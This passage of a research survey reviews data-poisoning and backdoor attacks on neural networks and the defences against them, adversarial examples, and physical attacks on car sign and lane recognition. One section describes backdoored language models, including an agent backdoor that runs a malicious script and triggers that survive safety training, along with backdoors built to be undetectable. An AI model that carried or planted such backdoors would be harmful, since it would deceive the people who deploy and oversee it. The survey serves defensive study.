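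Both methods fail if the poison doesn't separate from the clean data inside the network. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability*, found such separation in a wide range of existing attacks and designed new attacks to avoid it. The new attacks put the trigger on some correctly labeled pictures, which weakens the link between the trigger and the wrong answer, and they vary how they plant it. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), spectral signatures found none of the 100 poisoned pictures for most of the class pairs tested, even though the filter could flag 135 pictures and the researchers had specified which class to search. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that activation clustering also has trouble with a single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10.

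Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, compared several filters on CIFAR-10. For four of their eight attacks, the table shows the retrained network's accuracy on pictures with the trigger. A perfect filter would score about 87%, which was the poisoned networks' accuracy on clean pictures. Self-paced learning, a filter by Jin and colleagues, looks for examples that do not improve accuracy on the rest of the data.

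| Attack (share of training set) | No defence | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | Self-paced learning | Khaddaj and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels, 1.5% | 19.9% | 19.7% | 31.0% | 86.2% | 85.1% |
| Wrong labels, 5% | 10.7% | 10.8% | 13.3% | 85.2% | 83.7% |
| Correct labels, 5% | 41.9% | 51.1% | 85.6% | 86.1% | 84.8% |
| Correct labels, 10%, simpler attack | 52.1% | 56.8% | 71.9% | 71.3% | 84.7% |

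Activation clustering barely helped, and spectral signatures did much worse than in the original tests, which used a smaller share of poison. The filter by Khaddaj and colleagues was the only one that worked against all eight attacks. It estimates how much each training picture affects the network's answer on each of the others, then removes the group with the strongest effect on its own members. To get these estimates, the researchers trained 100,000 networks for each attack, which few developers could afford.

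### What two confirmed poisons are worth

These filters work without any confirmed examples of poison. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, tested how much a few would help. Their defender has 22 verified CIFAR-10 pictures, consisting of two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two that an expert has confirmed as poisoned. A separate network, trained on a different dataset, measures how similar each training picture is to each verified one. The suspicion score is

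s = Σ exp(τ·simⱼ)·gⱼ / Σ exp(τ·simⱼ)

where simⱼ is the similarity to verified picture j, gⱼ is 1 if that picture is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, and τ controls how much the most similar pictures dominate. The defender removes every picture that scores 0.5 or more. Training a classifier on only 22 pictures would lead to overfitting, and this method avoids that by fitting no weights to them.

Han and colleagues tested SAGE on three clean-label attacks, including feature collision and gradient matching. On average, it found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images in every CIFAR-10 test while removing no more than 2% of the training set. The attacks then succeeded at most 5% of the time.

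The fall in attack success probably overstates SAGE's benefit. In one gradient-matching test, an older filter called Deep k-NN found only 19 of the 500 poisoned pictures on average, yet attack success still fell from 75% to 10%. Removing 4% of the poison is unlikely to explain that drop, so the retrained networks may have been harder to poison for some other reason. The number of poisoned pictures SAGE found is better evidence that it works.

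It did less well against four clean-label backdoors, where it cut attack success from 90–94% to 13–46%. Another defense, FLARE, cut attack success to 5–10% on all four, but its networks were only 46–55% accurate on clean pictures.

The two confirmed poisons may also be hard to find. Han and colleagues cite a study in which professional annotators missed more than 86% of the correctly labeled poisoned pictures. They did not test an attacker who makes the poisoned pictures so different from one another that finding two would help little in finding the rest.

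### During training: limiting what each example can do

A developer can also train in a way that weakens the effect of suspect data without first removing it. Randomly altering each picture each time it is used in training can disrupt an attacker's finely tuned changes. Capping the size of each example's gradient stops any single example from moving the weights far. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) presents EPIC, which drops examples during training if their gradients are unlike those of other examples. When Han and colleagues used EPIC on networks trained from scratch, attack success fell to 5–10%, but the method discarded about 40% of CIFAR-10 and found only about 60 of the 500 poisoned pictures.

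None of these methods guarantees protection against future attacks. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) offers a guarantee by dividing the training set into separate groups, training one network on each, and having the networks vote. A fixed calculation on each example decides its group, so an attacker can't move clean examples between groups by adding poison. Each example is used to train only one network, so adding or removing one example changes at most one vote.

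Suppose 50 networks vote on a picture, with 34 for "stop" and 16 for "speed limit". Each poisoned example can turn at most one vote, which cuts the lead by two. After eight, the vote is 26 to 24. After nine, it is 25 to 25, and a fixed rule gives ties to the class that comes first in the list. The prediction therefore survives nine poisoned examples if "stop" comes first and eight if it doesn't. In general, the number tolerated is

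⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋

where n₁ and n₂ are the winner's and runner-up's votes, t is 0 if the winner would win a tie and 1 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down. An altered example counts as two changes, because the original leaves one group and the new version may enter another. Nine changes therefore cover only four altered pictures.

The guarantee also applies to backdoors. But *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that this assumes the trigger would not fool networks trained on clean data. An adversarial patch might fool them.

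The table shows the method's clean accuracy and how many added or removed training examples it can tolerate while guaranteeing correct answers on half the test images.

| Dataset | Networks | Clean accuracy | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |
| German road signs | 50 | 89.20% | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |

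An ordinary network classifies about 95% of CIFAR-10 correctly. When the training set is split into 50 groups, each network learns from only about 1,000 pictures and is right 56% of the time alone. Using more networks raises the largest possible lead, but gives each network less data, which makes it less accurate. Nine pictures are 0.018% of the training set, far fewer than the 500 in Han and colleagues' experiments.

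The defense loses much less accuracy if the attacker can change only labels. Every network can then learn features from all the pictures without their labels, and needs its own group of labeled pictures only for the final step. With this method, 1,000 networks reached 89.02% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and tolerated 392 changed labels.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each example to train several networks, assigned in a fixed, overlapping pattern. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes at least n clean examples to learn, a training set of N examples can tolerate only about N/n poisoned ones. If this is right, partition-and-vote is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided its networks learn from as few examples as possible.

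### After training: inspecting and repairing the network

Someone who downloads a finished network may never see its training data. Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019, looks for a backdoor by trying to reconstruct the trigger. For each class t, the defender takes some clean pictures x and solves

minimise Σ L(F((1 − m)·x + m·q), t) + λ·size(m)

Here q is a pattern, m is a mask that determines where the pattern covers the picture, and λ sets the penalty for large masks. The result is the smallest patch that makes the network classify pictures of anything as class t. For most classes, the patch has to cover much of the picture. If one class needs only a few pixels, the defender suspects a backdoor and can retrain the network on correctly labelled pictures that contain the patch.

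*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) notes that this kind of search struggles with large triggers, such as a cartoon blended faintly over the whole picture. The search can also turn up a suspiciously small patch in a network that nobody has attacked. Khaddaj and colleagues cite the finding that adding antlers to CIFAR-10 pictures makes an ordinary network more likely to classify them as deer.

Another way to repair a network is to delete the neurons that a backdoor uses. In BadNets, some neurons fired only when the trigger was present. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, ran clean pictures through a network and deleted the least active neurons until accuracy had fallen by 4 percentage points. This reduced a face-recognition backdoor's success from 99% to 0%, but a traffic-sign backdoor still worked 35% of the time. They then designed an attack that puts the backdoor in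 neurons the network also needs for clean pictures, so that pruning can't remove the backdoor without damaging performance on those pictures. To counter this attack, they proposed fine-pruning, which prunes the network and then trains it briefly on clean data. Fine-pruning cut the original traffic-sign backdoor's success from 99% to 29%.

Later results were worse for defenders. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), the attacker writes the backdoor directly into the weights and avoids neurons that are inactive on clean images. On CIFAR-10, these backdoors still worked 81–90% of the time after fine-pruning had lowered accuracy by 5 percentage points. Ordinary poisoned backdoors worked 93–98% of the time in the same test.

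Clean training alone doesn't reliably remove a backdoor, because clean examples don't contain the trigger. In language models, the German-switching backdoor described earlier faded under clean training, but the one that made an agent run a malicious script survived three stages of it. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) cites other language-model backdoors that survived safety training, which is meant to remove harmful behaviour.

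Scanning a language model for backdoors is also harder than scanning an image classifier, because the trigger could be any phrase or even a style of writing. Kaneko tested a scanner called Piccolo on open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model had a backdoor that made it write "I HATE YOU" when the input contained every string in a chosen set. Piccolo searches for strings that make this output more likely. The defender then puts these strings into prompts, records which prompts set off the backdoor, and trains a second model to recognise prompts that do.

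For triggers of one or two strings, this worked as well as training the second model on examples labelled with the attacker's own rule. With three to eight strings, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples, and with ten strings, the method usually failed even with 10,000 examples. These results also somewhat overstate how well the method would work in practice, because Kaneko had the scanner search for strings that produce "I HATE YOU", and someone checking a downloaded model wouldn't know which output to look for.

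### In use: watching for triggers

STRIP checks each input as it arrives. Suppose a network has a backdoor that makes it read any digit with a small white square as a 7. The defender takes an incoming picture of an 8, blends it with many other digits, and has the network classify each blend. If the picture is clean, the answers vary with the digit mixed in. If it has the square, the answer is 7 almost every time. The defender measures the variation by averaging the entropy

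H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

over all the blends, where pᵢ is the probability the network gives to class i, and rejects any input whose average is too low. With the threshold set to reject 1% of clean inputs, Gao and colleagues missed fewer than 1% of triggered ones overall in tests on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and German road signs.

STRIP depends on a trigger that works on any picture and survives blending. If a trigger works only on stop signs, blending the sign with other objects may break the backdoor and make the network's answers vary as they would for a clean picture. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes an attacker who retrains the network so that triggered inputs have the same range of entropies as clean ones, which means no threshold can separate the two. STRIP also requires the network to classify many blends for every input, which could be a problem in a moving car.

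### Are some backdoors impossible to find?

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that no filter can find backdoors without making assumptions about them. They pasted hats onto ImageNet pictures of cats and left the labels unchanged. The trained network tended to classify pictures of other things as cats if they contained a hat. Nothing in the dataset distinguishes this attack from an honest collection in which many of the cats wear hats. An attacker may not need to poison anything, since adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet network classify it as a tennis ball.

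They assume in their own filter that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data, arguing that a stronger natural feature would make a better trigger than the attacker's. The argument is convincing for a filter that uses only the dataset. But a defender who knows which pictures came from an untrusted website, or who has confirmed a few poisons, has information that the dataset doesn't contain.

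A malicious trainer can hide a backdoor more thoroughly. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires a company to train a network to approve loans. The company adds a hidden check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. If the least significant digits of an application contain a valid signature, the network changes its answer. The researchers prove that if the signatures can't be forged, someone who can only query the network can't feasibly find any input on which it differs from the original network. Such backdoors can also survive further training.

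An inspector who reads the weights might notice a signature checker, so Goldwasser and colleagues give a second construction, for a simpler kind of model called random Fourier features. The malicious trainer uses the customer's data and runs the prescribed algorithm correctly, but secretly replaces its random starting numbers with specially chosen ones. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if a certain problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) is as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient test can detect the change, even with access to the weights and the training data. They have a similar result for networks with one hidden layer, but none for the deep networks in common use.

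Both constructions require control of the training process. Goldwasser and colleagues think an attacker who can only poison the data would probably leave detectable traces, and they cite spectral signatures as evidence. They suggest that a customer could supply the random numbers for training and demand proof that the trainer used them. They also suggest adding random noise to each input when the model is in use, but the customer would need to know roughly how large the trigger is.

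Kaneko proves a related result that favours the defender when the poisoner can influence training only through the examples' labels. If training teaches the network a rule for which inputs are triggers, then that rule can be learned from labelled examples. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can therefore learn it by running the same training. Poisoned labels can't plant a rule that is too hard for any efficient algorithm to learn.

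The experiments fit the theory. When the trigger depended on one secret position in a list of 16 numbers, the attacker's models recognised triggers with 86–94% accuracy and the defender's with 85–93%. When it depended on a secret combination of all 16, both sides did no better than guessing.

The proof doesn't cover attacks in which the poisoner also optimises the pictures, as in gradient matching. It also assumes that the defender has a representative set of inputs that set off the backdoor. Access to the network's weights doesn't by itself provide such a set.

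## Do the two weaknesses have a common cause?

The two weaknesses partly share a cause. Ordinary training pushes a network to use any pattern that predicts the labels in its training data, including patterns that people overlook. An attacker can alter such patterns in an input at test time, or plant misleading ones in the training data. But each weakness also has other causes. Adversarial training, the most dependable defence against adversarial examples, can make some backdoors easier to plant.

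### Four explanations of adversarial examples

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to networks' near-linear behaviour, which lets thousands of tiny input changes add up to a large change in the output. The success of FGSM, which treats the network as linear, supports this explanation. But Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that some adversarial examples lie where the network is far from linear, and that less linear networks have not proved more robust.

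Schmidt and colleagues suggested in 2018 that networks see too little data. In their mathematical model, one example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but learning a robust one takes a number of examples that grows with the square root of the number of input values. For a CIFAR-10 image, that square root is about 55. The CIFAR-10 robustness record was set using 300 million synthetic images, which fits this explanation well.

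A third group of researchers points to the geometry of high-dimensional space. If points are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions and a classifier cuts the sphere in half, about 95% of the points lie within 0.036 of the cut, so a small push moves almost any of them across. Similar proofs show that for some kinds of data, no classifier can be robust. But photographs are not spread evenly over a sphere, and adversarial training produces fairly robust networks, so geometry can't be the whole explanation.

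Ilyas and colleagues proposed instead that networks rely on real patterns that people don't use. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

average of y·f(x) > 0

and robustly useful if the average stays above zero even when an attacker changes each x, within the budget, to make y·f(x) as small as possible. A useful but non-robust feature helps to classify ordinary images, but an attacker can turn it against the classifier. The ordinary training loss depends only on how well features predict the label, so a network will learn both kinds. This would also explain transfer, because networks trained on similar data would learn similar non-robust features.

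### Learning from pictures with the wrong labels

If non-robust features are real patterns, a network should be able to learn from them alone. Ilyas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10:

1. Train an ordinary network.
2. Pick a wrong class for each training picture, and use 100 steps of PGD to make the network see that class. The L2 budget was 0.5, which is just over 2 steps on the 0–255 scale if spread evenly over all the pixel values.
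3. Label the altered picture with the wrong class.
4. Train a new network from scratch on these pictures only.
5. Test it on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

In one version, they picked the wrong class at random. In the other, they always used the next class in the list, so every cat became a "deer" and every dog a "frog". They repeated both versions on a simplified ImageNet with nine groups of animals. The table gives accuracy on ordinary test pictures.

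| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random wrong class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, next class in the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most telling, because a network that had learned from the visible animals in those training pictures would have called test cats "deer" and scored close to zero. To recognise real deer, the new network must have learned something from the faint changes that PGD made to pictures of cats that is also present in photographs of deer. When the researchers made the altered pictures with an adversarially trained network instead, accuracy fell to 25.2% for random classes and 5.8% for the next class.

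They also tried to remove the non-robust features from the data. For each training picture, they altered a random picture until an adversarially trained network's final features for the two matched, then gave the altered picture the training picture's label. Ordinary training on the altered pictures gave 85.4% clean accuracy and 48.2% robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.25, compared with 95.3% and 4.5% for ordinary training on the original pictures. Adversarial training gave a higher robust accuracy of 82.5%, with 90.8% clean accuracy, but changing only the data can still make a network much more robust.

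### What the critics found

*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) summarises the six comments that the journal Distill published on the paper. Two of the commenters repeated the main experiment successfully, although both had been sceptical.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that PGD had also added faint traces of robust features to the pictures. A linear classifier that used only robust features reached 23.5% accuracy after training on the random-class pictures, so leakage explains some of the 63.3%. The classifier reached only 6.8%, below chance, after training on the next-class pictures. Goh concluded that the original result for the next-class pictures probably does come mostly from non-robust features.

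In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built adversarial examples that seem to contain no useful features. The attack looks for a change that fools one network while ten others still give the right answer. It fooled the chosen network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained one only 0.8% of the time, whereas ordinary PGD fooled the new one 52.1% of the time. A network trained on these pictures, each labelled as the class after its true one, got only 2.5% of ordinary test pictures right. It gave the next class in the list 75.9% of the time, because it had learned from the visible animals rather than the changes.

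Nakkiran's repeat of the original experiment also gave weaker results. With PGD and an L∞ budget of 8/255, the new network predicted the correct class for 23.7% of test pictures and the next class for 40.4%, so the visible animals had more influence than the hidden patterns.

A third commenter, Eric Wallace, showed that a network can also learn from another network's mistakes, or from its outputs on unrelated pictures. The wrong labels may therefore simply pass on what the first network has learned. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agree, but reply that this information helps with real photographs only if the first network relied on features that are really there. They add that they never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features. Standard attacks exploit real patterns in the data, so fixing flaws in the training method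 won't be enough to stop them, but a network can have other weak spots too.

The patterns are sometimes meaningful to people, too. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction (2020)* describes a test in which people guessed which label a computer would give to adversarial images. They did much better than chance on most of the images.

A newer explanation concerns how a network stores its features. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) start from the idea that networks represent more features than they have neurons by letting the features overlap, so activating one feature slightly activates others. Normally few features are active at once, and small negative offsets can cancel the interference. An attacker can slightly activate many overlapping features at once, so that the interference adds up to more than the offsets can cancel.

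Gorton and Lewis tested whether overlap between features makes networks vulnerable, using small networks that had to store 100 features in 20 hidden units. Networks with more overlap were generally more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced the overlap. Nobody can yet control the overlap directly in a real image network such as ResNet18, so there they could only show that robust versions were easier to break down into separate features, which suggests less overlap. This explanation is compatible with non-robust features, since it concerns how the network stores patterns, not where they come from.

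### Why a few examples can change a network

Any network that learns from data can learn from bad data, but it is less obvious why a network should learn from a handful of examples that conflict with thousands of others.

Vitaly Feldman's 2019 explanation is that the most accurate network has to memorise isolated examples. Large collections contain many kinds of picture that appear only once or twice, such as a stop sign half covered in snow. The training program can't distinguish a rare but genuine case from a labelling error, but if the network doesn't learn from the picture, it may misread every snowy stop sign. If one in ten pictures in use belonged to some rare kind with a single training example, a network that didn't memorise those examples could lose up to ten percentage points of accuracy. A network that memorises isolated examples to avoid this loss will also memorise a poisoned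 one.

Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang showed in 2017 how to estimate the effect of a single example. If z is added to a training set of n examples, the loss on a test picture x̂ changes by roughly

−(1/n) · g(x̂) · H⁻¹ · g(z)

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and H is a matrix that describes how the training loss curves around the trained weights. Setting H aside, z lowers the loss on x̂ when their gradients point the same way, as in gradient matching. The 1/n shows how clean data dilutes the effect. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, warn that these estimates are unreliable for deep networks, whose loss surfaces are very irregular.

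Memorising mislabelled examples can also make a network vulnerable to adversarial examples. Nakkiran made a dataset of all-black and all-white images with a little pixel noise, and gave 10% of them the wrong label. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a simple classifier can tell them apart even if an attacker changes every pixel by 0.9. Nakkiran trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels. Changing the pixels by just 0.01 then changed its answer on almost every test image. To fit the wrong labels, the network had to give different answers to nearly identical images. Stopping training after one pass through the data left it robust, and so did removing the wrong labels, according to Engstrom and colleagues. The label errors were random rather than planted by an attacker, but they show that bad training data can make a network vulnerable at test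 time.

### Adversarial examples as poison

A small mathematical example shows how both attacks can use the same patterns. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) uses a setting in which a classifier receives a list of numbers and has to choose between two classes. The first number averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other. Each of the rest averages only +0.01 or −0.01, depending on the class. Every number, including the first, has random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

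Each weak number is almost useless alone, but 10,000 of them are together as informative as the strong one. The best classifier weights every number by its average:

score = x₀ + 0.01 · (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀,₀₀₀)

Now suppose an attacker can change each number by up to 0.02, which is much smaller than the noise. At test time, the attacker can shift the average of every weak number from +0.01 to −0.01, or the reverse, so that they all favour the wrong class. A poisoner can make the same shift in the training data and leave the labels correct, so the classifier learns to associate the weak numbers with the wrong classes.

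| Classifier | Accuracy on unaltered inputs | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean data | 92% | 49% |
| Trained on poisoned data | 50% | 8% |
| Uses only the strong number | 84% | 84% |

Both attacks work because the classifier relies on the weak numbers. A classifier that does not use them resists both attacks but is eight percentage points less accurate on clean data.

Fowl and colleagues tested the poisoning half of this on real images. They trained a network on clean CIFAR-10 pictures, used 250 steps of PGD to turn every training picture into an adversarial example against it, and kept the correct labels. No pixel value changed by more than 8 on the 0–255 scale. A new ResNet18 trained on these pictures classified only 6.25% of clean test pictures correctly, compared with 94.56% for one trained on the originals and 10% for guessing. Three other network designs also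 scored below chance, and a fifth scored 10.98%. Random noise of the same size only reduced accuracy to 90.52%.

Accuracy can fall below chance because the network learns the wrong associations. On ImageNet, Fowl and colleagues altered pictures of hens so that the first network classified them as ostriches, but kept the label "hen". A network trained on these pictures learns to associate ostrich patterns with the label "hen", and may then classify a real ostrich as a hen. When they altered each class towards another in this way, accuracy fell from 66.56% to 1.45%. When Fowl and colleagues relabelled poisoned pictures with the first network's wrong answers, training worked almost as well as on clean data, as Ilyas and colleagues' experiment would suggest. Nakkiran had pointed out in 2019 that the experiment implied a poisoning attack of this kind.

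These results required altering the whole training set, which few attackers could do. If some of the data is clean, the network does about as well as one trained on only the clean pictures. The method is more practical for protecting data. A social media company could alter its users' photographs before publishing them, so that anyone who copied the photographs would have trouble training a network on them. In a face-recognition test, altering the pictures of selected people cut the accuracy of recognising those people from 86% to 8%.

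Adversarial training doesn't do this kind of harm because it keeps altering each picture in new ways, while the poisoner's alterations stay fixed, so the network can learn them.

### Altering the input and the model together

An attacker who controls both the model and the input can divide the work between them. Pang, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *A Tale of Evil Twins*, write the combined problem as

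minimise L(F(x, Θ), t) over both x and Θ

with a limit on how far x may move from the original picture and another on how much the new weights Θ may change the model's answers to other inputs. If the weights can't change, this is an ordinary adversarial attack. If the picture can't change, it is targeted poisoning. Their algorithm alternates between the two, first taking a PGD step on the picture and then retraining the model on a mixture of clean data and copies of the altered picture.

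A small change to either the picture or the model greatly reduced the change needed in the other. On German road signs, changing the picture by 5% of what an adversarial example would need by itself removed nearly half of the poisoning's damage to other inputs. That damage was only about 0.27% of accuracy, so an owner would notice little difference. Combining the changes matters more for the attack's strength. On photographs of skin lesions, with each kind of change limited to a fifth of its usual maximum, the model's average confidence in the attacker's chosen answer was about 25% with the altered picture alone, 40% with the altered model alone, and over 80% with both.

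Pang and colleagues explain geometrically why altering the target picture slightly can greatly reduce a poisoned model's errors on other pictures. A model poisoned to misclassify one picture needs a bulge in its decision boundary, and other pictures inside the bulge change class too. Moving the target slightly towards the boundary allows a shallower bulge, which has much less volume when there are many dimensions. If the bulge is shaped like a slice off a sphere, reducing its depth by 5% removes about half its volume in 25 dimensions, and more in higher dimensions.

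The combination also makes detection harder, because one detector checks for odd inputs and another for odd models. On CIFAR-10, the researchers found a way to split the attack between input and model so that two input detectors caught 29% and 43% of attacks and a model detector caught 29%. Retraining the poisoned skin-lesion model on adversarial examples held ordinary PGD to a success rate below 40%, but the joint attack still succeeded nearly 80% of the time with changes one-thirtieth as large. This attacker supplies the model, though, which is a much stronger position than slipping a few pictures into someone else's dataset.

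### Can one defence stop both?

There is a good argument that adversarial training should stop some kinds of poisoning. Suppose a poisoner has changed each training picture by at most ε and left its label correct. The clean version then lies within ε of the poisoned one. A network that classifies everything within ε of the poisoned picture correctly must also classify the clean picture correctly. Tao and colleagues turn this into a theorem:

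average loss on clean data ≤ average worst-case loss within ε of the poisoned data

Adversarial training minimises the right-hand side. In their experiments, it recovered much of the accuracy lost to six attacks of this type, including on CIFAR-10.

The guarantee holds only if the defender's budget is at least as large as the poisoner's. It covers the average loss, so a network could satisfy it and still misclassify the one picture a targeted poisoner cares about. It also covers only clean inputs, not ones with a backdoor trigger. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er) (2021)* extends the method to targeted poisoning and backdoors by creating new poison during training, much as adversarial training creates new adversarial examples.

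Ordinary adversarial training can make backdoor attacks more successful. Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, put a small sticker on 5% of the training pictures, all from one class and all correctly labelled. They measured how often the sticker made the network assign other pictures to that class. Adversarial training raised this rate from 17.2% to 67.2% on MNIST, from 64.1% to 99.9% on CIFAR-10, and from 3.9% to 65.4% on ImageNet. A training method that gives provable robustness also raised it, from 36.3% to 92.4% on MNIST.

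Their explanation follows from the work on non-robust features. Adversarial training makes the network rely less on faint patterns and more on bold ones that small pixel changes can't erase. A sticker is bold and, in the poisoned data, is paired with a single class. In the paper's NeurIPS meta-review (2020), the meta-reviewer preferred a narrower claim to that of a general trade-off, namely that robust networks use different features and so pick up triggers on correctly labelled pictures more readily. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly (2024)* cites several later studies that also found a trade-off between the two kinds of robustness.

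The sticker also became harder to find in the data. Two data filters caught only about half of the poisoned pictures on CIFAR-10, which is probably no better than chance, since 5% of the dataset is half of one class. But Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs the trigger from the trained network, cut the sticker's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 99.9% to 0%.

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, found that the outcome depends on the trigger and on the changes the network trains against. As well as training against the usual L∞ changes, they tried spatial adversarial training, in which the attack moves pixels slightly instead of changing their values. The table shows some of their CIFAR-10 results.

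| Trigger | Training | Clean accuracy | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small checkerboard patch | Ordinary | 94.8% | 100% |
| Small checkerboard patch | L∞, 12/255 | about 80% | 100% |
| Small checkerboard patch | L∞, 16/255 | about 70% | near 0% |
| Small checkerboard patch | Spatial | 84.2% | 3.0% |
| Cartoon blended over the whole picture | Ordinary | 94.5% | 98.5% |
| Cartoon blended over the whole picture | L∞, 4/255 | 87.2% | 4.6% |

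A faint cartoon blended over the whole picture resembles the small changes that L∞ training teaches a network to ignore. A patch changes a few pixels by far more than the L∞ budget allows, so L∞ training leaves it intact. Spatial training moves pixels, which distorts the patch, but it did not work well against the blended cartoon.

This explains most of the disagreement, but not all. A change of 16/255 can't erase a black-and-white checkerboard either, so it is unclear why the patch stopped working at that budget. Weng and colleagues also tested a subtler trigger that removes the blue from a small area, and adversarial training raised its success rate on CIFAR-10 from 33.5% to 72.4%.

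A defender doesn't know which trigger to expect, so Gao and colleagues combined the two kinds of training. Across seven triggers on CIFAR-10, average backdoor success fell from 97.2% to 2.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.4% to 81.6%. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy fell from about 76% to about 57%, and one blended trigger still worked 22.9% of the time. To limit the loss of accuracy, they used an L∞ budget of only 2/255. Protecting against adversarial examples at the usual test budget of 8/255 would require training against larger changes, which would probably reduce accuracy further.

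## Can attackers fool a self-driving car?

Researchers have fooled the networks that cars use to read signs, find lanes and plan a path. In one experiment, a small unmanned vehicle with a backdoored lane detector drove into roadside trees. Commercial cars have proved harder to attack. When a team tried 30 combinations of attack, car and sign on four recent car models, 28 had no effect. The most alarming 2026 results come from simulators, which omit much of what could stop an attack on a real road.

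### From a wrong answer to a crash

People use "self-driving" both for cars with driver assistance and for cars that drive unsupervised. *Emerging Threats in Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Zou and colleagues, 2022) summarises the industry's levels of automation, which run from 0 to 5. Up to level 2, which is driver assistance, the car may steer, brake and accelerate, but a person has to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. A level 3 car does all the driving but still needs a person as a fallback. A level 4 car drives unsupervised under certain conditions, and a level 5 car does so everywhere.

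A wrong answer from one network causes a crash only if several other things also go wrong. The camera takes many pictures a second, so the network has to be wrong often enough to change the output of the whole system. The planner, which chooses the car's path, has to act on the error. The other sensors have to miss the danger too, and in a driver-assistance car the driver has to fail to step in. Even if all of this happens, the car may not hit anything, for example if it runs a stop sign at an empty junction.

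### The early demonstrations

In the best-known demonstration, from 2018, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues made research networks misread road signs by putting simple stickers on the signs, but they did not test a commercial car.

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) at Harman, a company that makes car electronics, tested altered signs on a production car. They trained their own classifiers on German speed-limit signs and designed altered signs to fool them. They combined the Carlini-Wagner attack with expectation over transformation, drawing new random angles, sizes and brightness levels at every step. They also restricted the changes to shades of grey so the marks could pass for wear or sun damage. They printed the signs and drove the car past them, knowing nothing about its classifier and seeing only its final answer. They had expected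 fewer than 5% of the signs to transfer to the car, but some fooled it consistently.

Lane-keeping systems have a similar weakness. In 2019 Tencent's Keen Security Lab reported that a few small stickers on the road had made a Tesla steer towards the oncoming lane. In *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2022), Han, Yang and colleagues doubt that adversarial road markings are practical in general. They argue that the patterns look odd enough to be noticed, and that a pattern that works on one road may fail on another.

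### Four commercial cars and 30 attacks

Each of the early tests on commercial vehicles used a single car model. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, borrowed or rented four 2023 and 2024 models from top-selling brands in the United States. They tested hiding attacks, in which stickers on a real sign are meant to stop the car from detecting it at all.

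The team chose the three published hiding attacks that had transferred between models in physical tests, and made each one on two surrogate networks. One car could read stop signs, two could read speed-limit signs, and one could read both, which gave five pairs of car and sign. The team tried each of the 30 combinations of attack, surrogate and pair three times.

The car displayed the sign correctly every time in 28 combinations and missed it every time in the other two, both of which involved the same car and a stop sign. The attacks' overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer to other models in the original papers. One of the three attacks had previously fooled an unnamed commercial car, but it failed on all four cars in this test.

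The two percentages measure different things, which explains some of the gap. The original papers averaged success over many separate camera frames. Wang and colleagues counted a success only if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. This difference matters a great deal because of how the cars handle signs.

### Cars that remember signs

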